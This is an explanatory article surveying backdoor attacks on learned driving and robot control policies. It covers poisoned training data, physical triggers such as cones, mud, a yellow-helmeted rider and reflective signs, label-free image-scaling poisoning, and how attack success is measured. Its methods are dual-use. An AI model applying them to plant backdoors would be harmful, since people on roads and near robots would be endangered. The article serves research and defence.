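# Backdoors in robot and autonomous-driving control policies

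## What a backdoor in a control policy is

Many robots and self-driving vehicles choose their movements with a learned policy, a function that maps what the machine senses to its next action. Someone who can tamper with the training can hide an extra rule in that function, called a backdoor, which has no effect until a particular object, word or movement appears. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) describes a driving model with such a rule. On video from a car's front camera, it plans about as well in ordinary traffic as a model trained without tampering. When a delivery rider in a yellow helmet comes towards the car and the right response is to slow down, yield or stop, the model plans to drive on in 90.3% of cases, compared with 17.5% for the same design trained without tampering. The rider was pasted into recorded street scenes and no car moved, so both figures are rates of dangerous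 plans rather than collisions.

The hidden rule is a backdoor, which someone plants before deployment and which changes the model's behaviour only when a trigger is present. Here the trigger is the rider in the yellow helmet, and the target behaviour (what the attacker wants the policy to do) is to keep going. A trigger can also be a pattern of driving by neighbouring cars, as in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025). Many researchers call a backdoor a "trojan", including Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. The report concludes a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency began in 2020 to find backdoors in finished models.

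### Policies and how machines learn them

A policy π takes a state s and returns an action a. *Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) attacked a car controller in simulation. The controller's state is the positions and speeds of the vehicles on the road, and its actions are accelerations and lane changes. Each action changes the traffic, and the changed traffic is the next state, which makes this a closed loop. An open-loop test scores the policy's outputs against a recording of a human-driven car, so the outputs don't affect where the car goes. The yellow-rider figures come from an open-loop test.

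Most policies are trained in one of two ways. In imitation learning, developers record an expert at work and fit a network to output the expert's action for each observation. The simplest version is behavioural cloning, which *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes as reducing policy learning to supervised learning, or fitting a function to labelled examples. Training doesn't take into account why the expert acted, so if a few demonstrations pair a trigger with a bad action, the network fits those too. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a single network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says that VLAs are exposed to backdoors because they rely on demonstrations.

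Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The policy tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward r after each one. Training then shifts the policy towards actions with a high long-run total,

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. An attacker here has to corrupt experience: what the policy observes, what its actions bring about, or the rewards. How much of the training an attacker must control varies a good deal from study to study.

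Control systems also differ in how much of them is learned. A modular stack divides driving into perception (finding lanes, cars and people), prediction (forecasting where they will go), planning (choosing a path) and control (turning the path into steering, throttle and brake). An end-to-end system replaces these stages with one network that turns sensor data into a path or a steering command. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes a hybrid in which a model that handles both images and text takes in the camera image and outputs a decision in words, such as a lane change, which a conventional planner carries out.

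"Policy" means the whole chain from sensor to action, so a backdoor in any part of it is a backdoor in the policy, even if the part that issues the action is clean. The *BadDreamer* system has a network that forecasts the next frames of video and a separate module that turns the forecast into waypoints. Only the forecaster was trained on altered clips, from which it learned that riders in yellow helmets vanish. The waypoint module was trained on clean data, but it plans a path along a road that the forecast shows as empty.

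### The stop sign with a sticker

The idea entered machine learning in 2017 with an image classifier, not a control policy. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier to recognise US traffic signs but to label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever it carried a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. They tried three stickers: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. With each one, the classifier mislabelled more than 90% of stop-sign images. On clean images, its average accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a classifier without the backdoor. They then put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

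Apart from one photograph, the results in *BadNets* came from edited images. The paper suggests that a car could fail to stop at a junction, but it doesn't demonstrate this. Whether a real car would do so also depends on its planner, map and other sensors.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2017) came closer to attacking a control policy in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*. One of the networks they attacked steered a car in a driving simulator, and they retrained it to turn slightly right when a certain billboard stood at the roadside. Steering commands ranged from −1 to 1. The network's squared error was 0.018 on normal scenes, the same as before the attack, and 0.393 when the billboard was in sight. The simulated car left the track in the triggered run.

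### The two conditions

Both early papers contain the same pair of demands, and Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, write them out for policies. Slightly simplified, the attacker wants both of these averages, taken over all normal states s, to be as small as possible:

- **Attack success:** the average of L(π⁺(δ(s)), a⁺)
- **Stealth:** the average of |V(π⁺, s) − V(π, s)|

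Here π⁺ is the backdoored policy and π is the policy that the same training method would have produced without interference. The function δ adds the trigger to a state, so δ(s) is the same road or the same table with the trigger in it. The attacker's chosen action is a⁺, and L measures how far the policy's output is from a⁺. When the policy picks from a short list of actions, L is the probability that it picks anything other than a⁺. When actions are continuous, an exact match is unrealistic, so L is the largest gap in any component of the action. For example, if the attacker wants full throttle and straight wheels, and the policy is off by 0.1 on throttle and 0.02 on steering, L is 0.1. V(π, s) is the expected long-run reward of policy π from state s when no trigger appears.

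The success condition requires the policy to be close to the attacker's target on triggered inputs, and the stealth condition requires it to stay close to the clean policy on all other inputs. Rathbun and colleagues measure closeness by comparing rewards, so two policies can count as close even if they drive quite differently. Shuai and colleagues use a stricter standard, requiring the corrupted model's outputs to resemble the clean model's on every trigger-free input.

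Ordinary testing measures only stealth. A buyer runs the policy on situations from normal operation and accepts it if the score is high enough. None of those situations contains the trigger, so the test estimates V(π⁺, s), which the attacker deliberately preserves. To estimate L, the buyer would need δ, which the attacker keeps secret. More test data of the same kind does not help. In the digit-recognition experiments that open *BadNets*, the backdoored networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the honest network's, and sometimes lower.

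This argument depends on an assumption that Rathbun and colleagues state explicitly, that triggered states never occur in the normal task. An odd patch of pixels satisfies it, but a yellow helmet does not, because a long enough road test would include one. Objects that resemble a physical trigger can also activate the backdoor. In *BadDreamer*, a rider in blue set off the unsafe plan in 29.7% of cases and a yellow bicycle in 36.8%, both well above the 17.5% for the model without the backdoor when shown the yellow rider itself. A tester with many riders in the test set would probably notice that something was wrong but not be able to identify the cause.

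### When the output is a motion

A classifier's mistake is complete once it outputs a label, but the harm from a control policy's wrong action depends on where the action happens. Sudden acceleration on an empty road, for example, may do no harm. The action also affects the policy's later inputs. Liu and colleagues observe that a driving network works on a stream of input, so one wrong steering decision can lead to a series of others.

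A trigger's effect also depends on how long it stays in view. A moving machine may pass an object in a second or lose sight of it behind a van, which can't happen with a sticker in a single photograph. The *BadDreamer* forecaster works from four frames at once. Its unsafe-plan rate was 90.3% when the rider appeared in all four, and 75.3% in a looser test that also included clips with the rider in only some of them.

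The attacker also has more behaviours to choose from. *TrojanTO* (2025) separates action-level backdoors, where a trigger causes one particular action for as long as it is present, from policy-level backdoors, where it switches the machine to another goal, such as driving to a hospital instead of a school. An attacker who can turn the trigger on and off at the right moments can take over a whole journey with an action-level backdoor. For robot arms, attacks are usually divided into untargeted ones, which only spoil the task, and targeted ones, which make the arm carry out a different task from start to finish. Targeted attacks are much harder. Huang and colleagues followed triggered runs in simulation stage by stage and found that an earlier attack, GoBA, nearly always got the arm to approach the trigger object, but the share of runs still on course dropped by 49.8 percentage points between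 lifting the object and releasing it.

### Neighbouring failures

Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make an honestly trained network fail. *DeepBillboard* (2018) generated billboard images that pushed the average steering error of untampered driving networks as high as 26.44 degrees. The billboard of Liu and colleagues, by contrast, works because they retrained the network to respond to it. The maker of an adversarial billboard has to search for an existing weakness and accept whatever strange pattern the search turns up, while a backdoor attacker picks a trigger and trains the weakness in. An adversarial input can also draw only on what the network already does, whereas a backdoor can teach a robot a sequence of actions it could not perform before, according to *AttackVLA* (2025).

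Some attacks both tune the trigger's appearance and alter the policy's weights. Huang and colleagues, for instance, first adjust the look of the trigger object against an unmodified policy, then train the backdoor in. Showing the trigger to a clean copy of the policy tests whether the behaviour depends on the altered weights. It did in their simulated trials, where clean policies completed the attacker's task 0.0% of the time with the trigger present and backdoored ones completed it 78.2% of the time on average.

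Accidental shortcuts resemble backdoors more closely. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a classic example: a network that learns to drive from pictures of the road and the dashboard may learn to brake whenever the brake indicator is already lit, because the light and the braking occur together in the recordings. de Haan and colleagues found such mistakes in standard control tasks and in realistic driving settings, and found that giving the policy more information could make it worse. Like a backdoor, the brake-light rule depends on a cue that should not determine the policy's actions. But nobody chose this cue, and it appears in everyday driving, so a closed-loop test has a fair chance of exposing the fault even if nobody searches for a trigger.

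A backdoor also differs from a break-in to the vehicle's software. An analyst can read malicious program code and more or less work out what it does, but a network is a set of matrices whose meaning, as Liu and colleagues note, is implicit. In a backdoored vehicle, every program runs as its engineers wrote it. If the supplier shipped the backdoor, checking that the weights file matches the one the supplier shipped will not reveal it. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker needs only the object at the roadside, not a connection to the vehicle.

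These borders are less clear when a common object sets off a failure in a policy that nobody has attacked. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found natural counterparts to most known kinds of planted backdoor in ordinary networks for images and text. Reese and colleagues call such flaws natural trojans and say that they blur the line between a flawed model and an attacked one. The definition in *BadNets* requires the backdoored model's answer on a triggered input to differ from the honest model's. A natural trojan doesn't meet this requirement, because the honest model itself misbehaves, so under that definition it is an adversarial example, though an unusually convenient one for an attacker. In practice, an investigator with one suspicious policy and no clean copy to compare it with cannot tell from its behaviour whether the flaw was planted.

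If someone rewrites the command that reaches a robot and the robot obeys, with its weights unchanged, the policy is working correctly on a bad input. Huang and colleagues class this as an inference-time attack. If a particular word in the command activates a rule learned through poisoned training, the word is a trigger and the rule is a backdoor. Overwriting the weights of a running machine falls between these categories. The resulting behaviour can be identical to a backdoor's, but the attacker breaks into the software after deployment, and the remedies are those for break-ins.

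### How studies count success

Three rates recur in this research. The clean success rate is the share of trigger-free trials in which the backdoored policy completes its proper task, and it is used as a proxy for stealth. The attack success rate is the share of triggered trials that meet the study's own criterion for a successful attack. The poisoning rate is the share of training material that the attacker altered. Its unit varies between studies, so one per cent of demonstrations is not comparable to one per cent of time steps. Shuai and colleagues count short video clips, Huang and colleagues count whole demonstrations, and Rathbun and colleagues count the states in which the trigger appears.

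The attack success rate causes the most confusion, because similar percentages can describe very different events.

| Study | What counts as success | Where | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | A stop sign gets the label "speed limit" | Single images | Over 90% |
| Ni and colleagues | The model's written advice is to accelerate suddenly, with a red balloon in a pedestrian's hand | Answers to camera images | 92% |
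| Shuai and colleagues | The planned path continues where the car should yield | Recorded clips, open loop | 90.3% |
| Huang and colleagues, untargeted | The arm fails its instructed task | 80 runs on a real robot arm | 90.0% |
| Huang and colleagues, targeted | The arm completes the attacker's task | The same 80 runs | 57.5% |

The last two rows describe the same runs of the same robot. The gap can be wider in simulation. In one set of triggered runs, GoBA made the arm fail its own task 94.2% of the time and complete the attacker's task 35.6% of the time. A paper could accurately report only the higher figure, but a reader could easily mistake it for how often the attacker controlled the robot. *BadVLA* (2025) reports simulated attack success rates above 95%, but it computes them from task success with and without the trigger, so an arm that freezes scores the same as one that strikes someone.

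Untargeted rates also include failures unrelated to the attack. In tests by Huang and colleagues, OpenVLA, a widely used VLA, failed 56.0% of the long simulated tasks with the trigger object in view and no backdoor. Their backdoored real arm failed 40% of its trials without the trigger. The useful measure is the excess over a clean policy's failure rate in the same scene. For the yellow rider, the excess is 90.3% minus 17.5%, or about 73 percentage points.

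Some robot results also come from recorded data rather than robot runs. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) reports attack success on 100 recorded frames from robot-arm datasets. A policy that outputs the wrong motion on a frame meets the formal definition's success condition, but this doesn't show whether the arm would have reached anything.

Closed-loop tests come closer to measuring what matters, but their scores can also be misleading. Bench2Drive is a set of 220 short simulated routes. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), the factor for hitting a pedestrian is 0.50, so a car that hits a pedestrian and completes the route with no other infraction still scores 50 out of 100. The stricter success rate counts only routes without any infraction.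 *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that the benchmark's comfort metric mostly measures how long a vehicle stands still, with a correlation of 0.97 across eight models, so a trigger that made a car stop in its lane would probably improve its comfort score.

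## Objects and stains on the road as triggers for cameras

A physical trigger is an object, a stain or a person that an attacker can place where a camera will see it, like the Post-it on the stop sign in *BadNets*. On a road, the trigger has to work however the camera captures it, look innocent, and be rare enough not to set off the backdoor by accident. It is fairly easy to meet any two of these requirements, but harder to meet all three. A faint pattern looks innocent and is rare, but cameras don't capture it reliably. A large chessboard is rare and easy to see, but it looks odd on a road. A traffic cone is visible and looks innocent, but a test drive might pass dozens of them and set off the backdoor.

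### Why the demands conflict

An attacker can't control how far the camera will be from the trigger, at what angle it will see it or where in the frame the trigger will appear. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained an object detector built on a transformer (the network design behind most language models) to respond to a trigger in one corner of an image. When they moved the trigger across 144 positions in test images, it worked only about 4% of the time on average. To address this, they used a mug as the trigger and trained on views of it from several sides, at several sizes and in several places.

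A backdoor that responds to many views of an object will probably respond to similar objects too, which makes its trigger less rare. The same problem arises when the trigger is a relation between objects. *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) uses a person holding an umbrella overhead, which makes the detector label the person a stop sign or miss them. The detector responds to the umbrella's position relative to the person, which changes little with the light or the viewing angle. In phone videos taken from 1 to 17 m away, the attack succeeded more than 98% of the time. But the attacker can only change labels, not add images, so the pose has to be in the training data already. It appeared in 1,779 of 118,287 images (1.5%), and the attack needs it in more than about 0.9%. A trigger that common would appear in any road test in a city on a rainy day.

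Innocent-looking triggers get past some automated checks. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), Liao, Cao and colleagues asked a vision-language model to look for anomalies in road images with triggers painted in. It flagged 6% of the images with cones and 3% of those with mud. *FIGhost* (2025) proposes that attackers use fluorescent ink on traffic signs instead, on the grounds that an object on the road affects every vehicle that passes and someone has to go back to remove it.

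### From an image to a steering command

A lane detector takes a frame from the front camera and outputs the lane boundaries, each as a series of points. According to *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020), a typical lane-centring system then fits a curve through each series of points and sets the car's path midway between the left and right boundaries. A controller calculates the steering angle that keeps the car on that path. If the detected boundaries bend left, the car steers left.

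In the production system that Sato and colleagues studied, the steering angle could change by at most 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second. At 45 mph, a single wrong frame therefore moves the car no more than 0.3 mm sideways, even if the controller asks for a 90-degree turn. The car has to move 0.735 m sideways to leave a highway lane, so the error must persist over many frames while the car's own swerve changes what the camera sees. Sato and colleagues designed dirty-looking road patches that mislead an untampered detector, which makes them adversarial examples rather than backdoors. In simulated driving built from 80 recorded road scenes, the patches took the car out of its lane in less than a second on average, while an average driver needs about 2.5 seconds to react.

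Detectors find the boundaries in different ways. Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, distinguish four families:

- segmentation, which decides for each pixel whether it lies on a lane line
- row-wise classification, which picks one position per line in each row of the image
- curve fitting, which outputs the coefficients of a curve
- anchor-based detection, which starts from straight candidate lines and adjusts them

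Most research scores all of these detectors on single images, by counting the predicted points that fall within 20 pixels of the correct position. Sato and Chen compared this score with how well the same detectors kept a simulated car in its lane. Without an attack, the correlation was strongly negative (−0.55 or lower), so detectors with better scores tended to keep the car in its lane less well. One reason is that the score gives the boundaries of distant lanes the same weight as those of the car's own lane. An attack success rate that counts points in the same way therefore poorly predicts where the car would go.

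### Two traffic cones

Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, made the first backdoor attack on lane detection. Their trigger was two traffic cones close together, one upright and one fallen, on the adjacent lane near the boundary. Cones are common, so they fixed both the shape and the position of the pair so that the trigger would be rare. They searched common traffic datasets for this arrangement and didn't find it.

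They planted the backdoor in two ways. In one, they added the cones to training images and redrew the lane boundary in the label so that it bent the wrong way, which anyone who checked the labels could notice. In the other, the full-size training images show no cones and have correct labels. But software shrinks images before training, and these images are altered so that shrinking turns each one into a picture of a different road, with the cones on it and a bend in the opposite direction. The label no longer matches the image used for training, but a reviewer who looks only at the full-size images sees nothing wrong.

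Han and colleagues attacked one detector from each of the four families, using images from TuSimple, a public set of highway scenes. For the false-label attack, they altered between 20 and 100 of its 3,626 training images, or at most 2.8%. They report an overall success rate of about 96%, but argue that such rates may not show how far off course the car would go. They therefore also measured a rotation angle, which is the angle, seen from the car, between the point where the lane leads and the point where the detector predicts it leads.

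On 50 test images with the cones added, the false-label attack turned the predicted direction by 18.5 to 25.7 degrees on average, depending on the detector. Clean detectors were off by 0.8 to 3.1 degrees on the same images. The correct-label attack produced errors of 21.3 to 34.9 degrees. Without the cones, the backdoored detectors were about as accurate as clean ones. A car that drove 10 m at 23 degrees off course would end up 3.9 m to one side, roughly the width of a lane.

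These angles come from single edited images. Han and colleagues also ran backdoored detectors on two real vehicles, a Baidu Apollo development car and a small unmanned ground vehicle, in a car park and on an ordinary road. In one run, the small vehicle misidentified a right turn as a left turn, steered left and hit roadside trees. Cones can therefore make a real vehicle steer the wrong way, but how often this works is unknown because the paper shows individual runs without a success rate.

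### Mud on the road or the lens

Fixing the cones' shape and position made the trigger rare but also unreliable, because a moving car sees the cones grow, shift and change angle as it approaches, and the light may differ from that in the training images. In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) replaced the cones with mud. Their trigger is a scatter of brown pixels with no set shape, and the backdoor should fire whenever enough of these pixels appear together, whether the mud is on the road or on the lens. They also added simulated sunlight, shadow, rain and snow to the training triggers.

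To compare the two triggers, they trained detectors to shift every boundary 60 pixels sideways, with 10% of the training images altered in each case. Success here means the share of lane points that land within 20 pixels of where the attacker wants them. These are the results for LaneATT, an anchor-based detector, on edited single images:

| Condition | Two cones | Mud |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger as in training | 94.2% | 94.4% |
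| Different position | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| Different viewpoint | 64.1% | 94.4% |
| Different size | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Sunlight | 51.4% | 92.0% |
| Shadow | 52.4% | 94.1% |
| Rain | 78.6% | 93.8% |
| Snow | 60.3% | 92.4% |

A backdoor that has no effect probably still scores a little over 50% on this measure. On PolyLaneNet, a curve-fitting detector, two cruder triggers scored between 52.6% and 53.1% in every condition, including the one used in training. If that is the baseline, the cones failed completely in sunlight and shadow. The difference between cones and mud is clearer when the target behaviour is to make all the boundaries disappear, because inactive backdoors score much lower there. Averaged over all conditions, the cones achieved this 39.7% of the time on LaneATT and the mud 96.9%.

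It's less clear whether the mud's lack of shape is what helped. In training, the mud appeared at random places in the image, while the cones always appeared in the same place. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tried a brown square in a fixed position. Under changes of position, shape, viewpoint and size, the square averaged 71.3% on LaneATT, compared with 92.3% for shapeless mud without the simulated weather. But the square differed from the mud in both shape and placement, so much of the gain may come from more varied training.

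They then put the backdoored LaneATT on a Jetbot, a small robot car, and drove it at 1 km/h along a straight indoor track. It left its lane in 55 of 60 runs with mud stickers on the track, in 49 of 60 with a slightly dirty lens and in 4 of 60 with neither. The last result shows that the backdoored detector rarely fails without a trigger. However, all 180 runs used that detector, and a dirty lens might also confuse one without a backdoor, so the backdoor may not have caused all 49 failures. Mud is also common on real roads, so a road test in bad weather could well set off the backdoor before an attacker does.

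Liao and colleagues later tested both attacks again without deliberately changing the weather or viewpoint. On TuSimple, the results for cones and mud were within four percentage points of each other on all four detectors. On CULane, a dataset of busy city scenes, mud did no better than cones on any detector and about nine points worse on two. The two triggers are also level in the first row of the table. Mud seems to have an advantage only when conditions change.

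Liao and colleagues' own attack uses an image generator to paint a small cone or patch of mud where the detector is most sensitive. Its average success rate against LaneATT on CULane was 76.4%, compared with 63.7% for the original cone attack. With real cones on closed roads, photographed by day and by night, the rate was 57%. It fell to between 45% and 49% when they added simulated rain, blur or occlusion to the photographs. They call this drop slight and the attack robust. However, these results would be poor evidence of robustness if the measured success rate were also around 50% with the backdoor inactive, and only a clean detector's score on the same photographs could show whether it is.

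Backdoors with mud or painted triggers were hard to remove. Further training on clean images lowered the success rate of Liao and colleagues' attack from 74.2% to 63.7%, and that of the 2024 mud attack by 7.4%. Deleting neurons from the network ruined lane detection before it removed either backdoor.

### Flooding or blinding an object detector

An object detector draws boxes around the cars, people and other things in an image and gives each box a label and a confidence score. In *Detector Collapse*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) built two backdoors that disable the whole detector rather than hide or mislabel one object. The flooding backdoor fills the image with false boxes, and the blinding backdoor makes the detector treat everything as background. Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker controls the entire training process, which is much more control than the lane attacks require.

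Researchers score detectors' accuracy from 0 to 100. On edited images containing the trigger, a clean version of YOLOv5, a widely used detector, scored 32.6. The version with the flooding backdoor scored 2.1, and the version with the blinding backdoor scored 8.5. On images without the trigger, both backdoored versions scored within 1.2 points of the clean one. Flooding also slows the detector, because it has to sort through all the false boxes to discard duplicates. On a fast graphics card, the time per image rose from 5.1 to 114.3 milliseconds. A car at 45 mph travels about 10 cm in the shorter time and 2.3 m in the longer one.

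For the physical tests, Zhang, Hu and colleagues filmed 100 frames at each of five positions between 1 and 5 m from the camera, and at each of five positions between 15 and 165 degrees. They compared fixed patterns with a real basketball:

| Trigger | Average over distances | Average over angles | Farthest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard pattern | 34.7% | 51.6% | 0.0% |
| Fixed basketball picture | 37.6% | 47.9% | 0.0% |
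| Real basketball | 75.0% | 76.3% | 40.5% |

The fixed picture of a basketball did about as badly as the chessboard, so the choice of a basketball can't explain the difference. For the real ball, the detector had been trained on many slightly different basketballs from an image generator, and it had learned the general look of a ball instead of one arrangement of pixels. A ball also looks much the same from every side, unlike a flat print, so a less symmetrical object might do worse. Even so, 5 m is a very short range on a road. A car at 45 mph covers it in a quarter of a second, so these results are more relevant to a slow robot or a parking car.

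### Driving models that plan from video

Most of the models in these attacks are old. Faster R-CNN, the other detector in *Detector Collapse*, dates from 2015, and the lane detectors date from 2018 to 2023. Each model is also only one component of a modular stack. A model that plans from video may have no separate list of lane boundaries or object boxes to corrupt, but *BadDreamer* shows an attacker can corrupt its forecast of the road instead.

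The backdoored forecaster of Shuai and colleagues erased the rider in the yellow helmet from all four predicted frames in 92.5% of recorded test clips, while an untampered forecaster lost the rider in 18.8%. In 86.2% of clips, the backdoored forecaster erased the rider and the resulting plan was also unsafe. When only 2.5% of the training clips were altered instead of 5%, both failures occurred together in 70.0% of clips, but the overall rate of unsafe plans fell only from 90.3% to 83.8%.

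The rider grows and moves between frames as a real one would, so the trigger has some of the variety that the fixed cones lacked. But Shuai and colleagues tested only one trigger on one system, using front-camera clips. A car that also carries LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, might still detect a rider missing from the camera's forecast, unless the trigger worked on both sensors.

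## Triggers for LiDAR and for combined camera and LiDAR detection

A LiDAR measures where surfaces are and how strongly they reflect infrared light, but not their colour, so a yellow helmet and a blue one of the same shape produce similar readings. A trigger for a LiDAR therefore has to be a solid object or an unusually reflective surface, and large or bright enough for the sensor to detect.

### How a scan becomes a box

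A LiDAR sends out short infrared pulses in known directions and times the echoes. An echo that arrives after time t comes from a surface at distance r = ct/2, where c is the speed of light, so an echo after 67 nanoseconds comes from 10 m away. The sensor combines this distance with the two angles of the pulse to get a point (x, y, z), and stores the intensity of the returned light with it. The points from one sweep make up a point cloud. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024) explains that a missing echo registers as empty space. A surface that absorbs the light or reflects it elsewhere can therefore go undetected.

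The pulses spread apart as they travel, so distant objects return fewer points. A flat object of width w and height h that faces the sensor at distance d returns about

N ≈ wh / (d² Δθ Δφ)

points, where Δθ and Δφ are the horizontal and vertical angles between neighbouring pulses, in radians. Take a plate 0.3 m wide and 0.2 m high, and assume steps of 0.2 degrees horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically. At 10 m, the pulses land 3.5 cm apart sideways and 7 cm apart vertically, and the plate returns about 25 points. At 40 m, the gaps are 14 cm and 28 cm, and the average is 1.5 points. The rows of pulses are then further apart than the plate is tall, so some scans miss it completely.

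Like an image detector, a 3D object detector draws boxes, but it works from the whole point cloud, and each box also has a depth and a heading. Many detectors first divide the space into cells. VoxelNet and SECOND use small blocks called voxels, while PointPillars uses vertical columns. A network summarises the points in each cell, detects patterns across neighbouring cells and proposes boxes. The system then discards duplicate boxes and those with confidence below a threshold. A backdoor can make a box disappear, change its size or give it the wrong class.

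### From loose points to a bag on the roof

The first backdoors for point clouds attacked classifiers, which receive the points of a single object and label it. Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, inserted a cluster of at most 32 points close to the object to imitate an item such as a ball carried by a pedestrian. Some of their test objects were vehicles and people cut out of KITTI, a public dataset of street scenes recorded from a car with cameras and a LiDAR. They tried 36 attacks on three classifier designs, and every attack succeeded on at least 87% of the test objects. The position of the cluster mattered more than its shape. But they inserted all the points digitally, and the classifier didn't have to find the object in a street scene first.

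In *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained a detector called PIXOR to miss any car with a bulky object on its roof. They added simulated objects to cars in the training scans and deleted those cars' bounding boxes from the labels. To test the backdoor with real objects, they put a cargo bag 1.1 m long on the roof of a stationary sedan and drove a car with a LiDAR towards it, from 30 m away to 5 m. The backdoored detector missed the sedan in 96% of 187 scans with the bag, and in 97% of 130 scans with an exercise ball of 0.4 m radius. These rates include any misses that a clean detector would also make with the same object on the roof.

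Smaller triggers were less reliable. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues digitally added balls to KITTI scans, the attack succeeded 92% of the time with a radius of 0.4 m and 71% with a radius of 0.2 m. After training with the cargo bag as the trigger, the detector also missed the real sedan in 76% of scans with a cardboard box on the roof and 76% with a suitcase. Roof luggage is common in holiday traffic, so the backdoor would not stay hidden for long.

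### A sign in the rear window

*MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025) used a much smaller trigger, an 8-by-12-inch metal plate on a car's rear window, disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign. The plate is about the size of the one in the worked example, so it returns few points at a distance. But window glass also returns few points, so a bright patch there stands out.

How bright the patch looks depends on its material. A polished surface acts like a mirror, giving a strong echo when the laser hits it squarely but sending most of the light elsewhere at other angles. A rough, matt surface scatters light in many directions, so some of it gets back to the sensor from most angles. Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues gave each material a score in which scattering counted for 80% and mirror-like reflection for 20%. They used values for infrared light of 905 nanometres, which most car LiDARs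 emit. Titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, came first. They then tested plates and paper signs on a real car:

| Surface | Predicted score | Success on real scans |
|---|---|---|
| Titanium dioxide paint | 0.26 | 95.91% |
| Aluminium | 0.21 | 37.25% |
| Copper | 0.20 | 78.43% |
| White paper | 0.17 | 46.05% |

The score correctly predicted the best material but got the rest of the order wrong. It ranked aluminium second, but aluminium did worse than paper. The signs were similar in size and appearance, so material clearly matters, but the formula doesn't explain why.

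The triggers in the training data were simulated, so each simulated point needed a realistic intensity. Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues started from the Oren–Nayar model, a standard description of how rough surfaces scatter light. It requires the angles at which light arrives and leaves, which they didn't know for recorded scans, so they averaged over all angles:

R ≈ (ρ/π)(A + 4B/3π)

Here R is the reflected intensity, ρ is the share of light that the material scatters, and A and B depend on the material's roughness. With the values for titanium dioxide, R is about 0.26. The simulation also reduces the number of points on the plate with distance, but it sets a minimum, so the simulated plate appears in every scan, while a real one can vanish at 40 m.

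Modelling the intensity may have contributed less than it seems. On MVX-Net, a detector that combines camera and LiDAR data, the attack succeeded 95.91% of the time with the modelled intensity and 91.83% with random intensities. Many of the rates in *MOBA* match fractions of 49 (95.91% is 47 out of 49), which suggests that each comes from about 50 cases. If so, the modelled intensity produced only two more successful attacks than random intensities did. Ignoring intensity altogether lowered the rate to 81.63%, a more convincing difference.

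For the main physical test, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues trained the detectors on KITTI, with 15% of the training data altered, and tested them on about 500 real scans with matching camera images. The backdoor was meant to shrink the car's bounding box, and it succeeded 93.87% of the time on VoxelNet, 94.00% on SECOND and 90.23% on PointPillars. The success rate was no lower on MVX-Net, even though the camera images used in training were unaltered. Making the car disappear from MVX-Net's output worked only 58.33% of the time. When only 5% of the training data was altered, the success rate for shrinking boxes fell to 70% on VoxelNet and 65% on MVX-Net.

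In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues adapted two older attacks to use their own small, flat sign and tested them on the same real scans. They report that the roof-object attack of 2022 achieved 34% to 43%, and that BadLiDet, a 2023 attack that adds small clusters of points, achieved 40% to 50%. The roof attack was designed for bulky objects, and in its original form it had hidden a real car in 96% of scans. The comparison therefore shows that the older methods work poorly with a small, flat sign, but it is not evidence that they fail outdoors.

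### A camera trigger that shrinks a 3D box

An attacker can also corrupt a combined detector without affecting the LiDAR data at all. In Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BadFusion*, the trigger is a small coloured patch in the camera image, which imitates a sticker on a car. The difficulty is that most of the patch never reaches the part of the network that places boxes. A typical combined detector works like this:

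1. It projects each LiDAR point onto the camera image, to find the pixel that shows the same spot.
2. A separate network turns the image into features, which are numbers that describe the colours, edges and shapes around each pixel.
3. Each LiDAR point takes the image features at its own pixel.
4. The detector places 3D boxes using the points and their image features together.

Step 3 uses only the parts of the image where LiDAR points land. The patch covered 225 pixels (15 by 15), but usually only 25 to 35 of them coincided with a LiDAR point. Those pixels changed from scan to scan, so the detector would sample different parts of a detailed pattern each time. Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues therefore used a plain patch, which looks the same whichever pixels are sampled, and put it where the LiDAR points are dense. During an attack, they predicted that place from the camera image alone.

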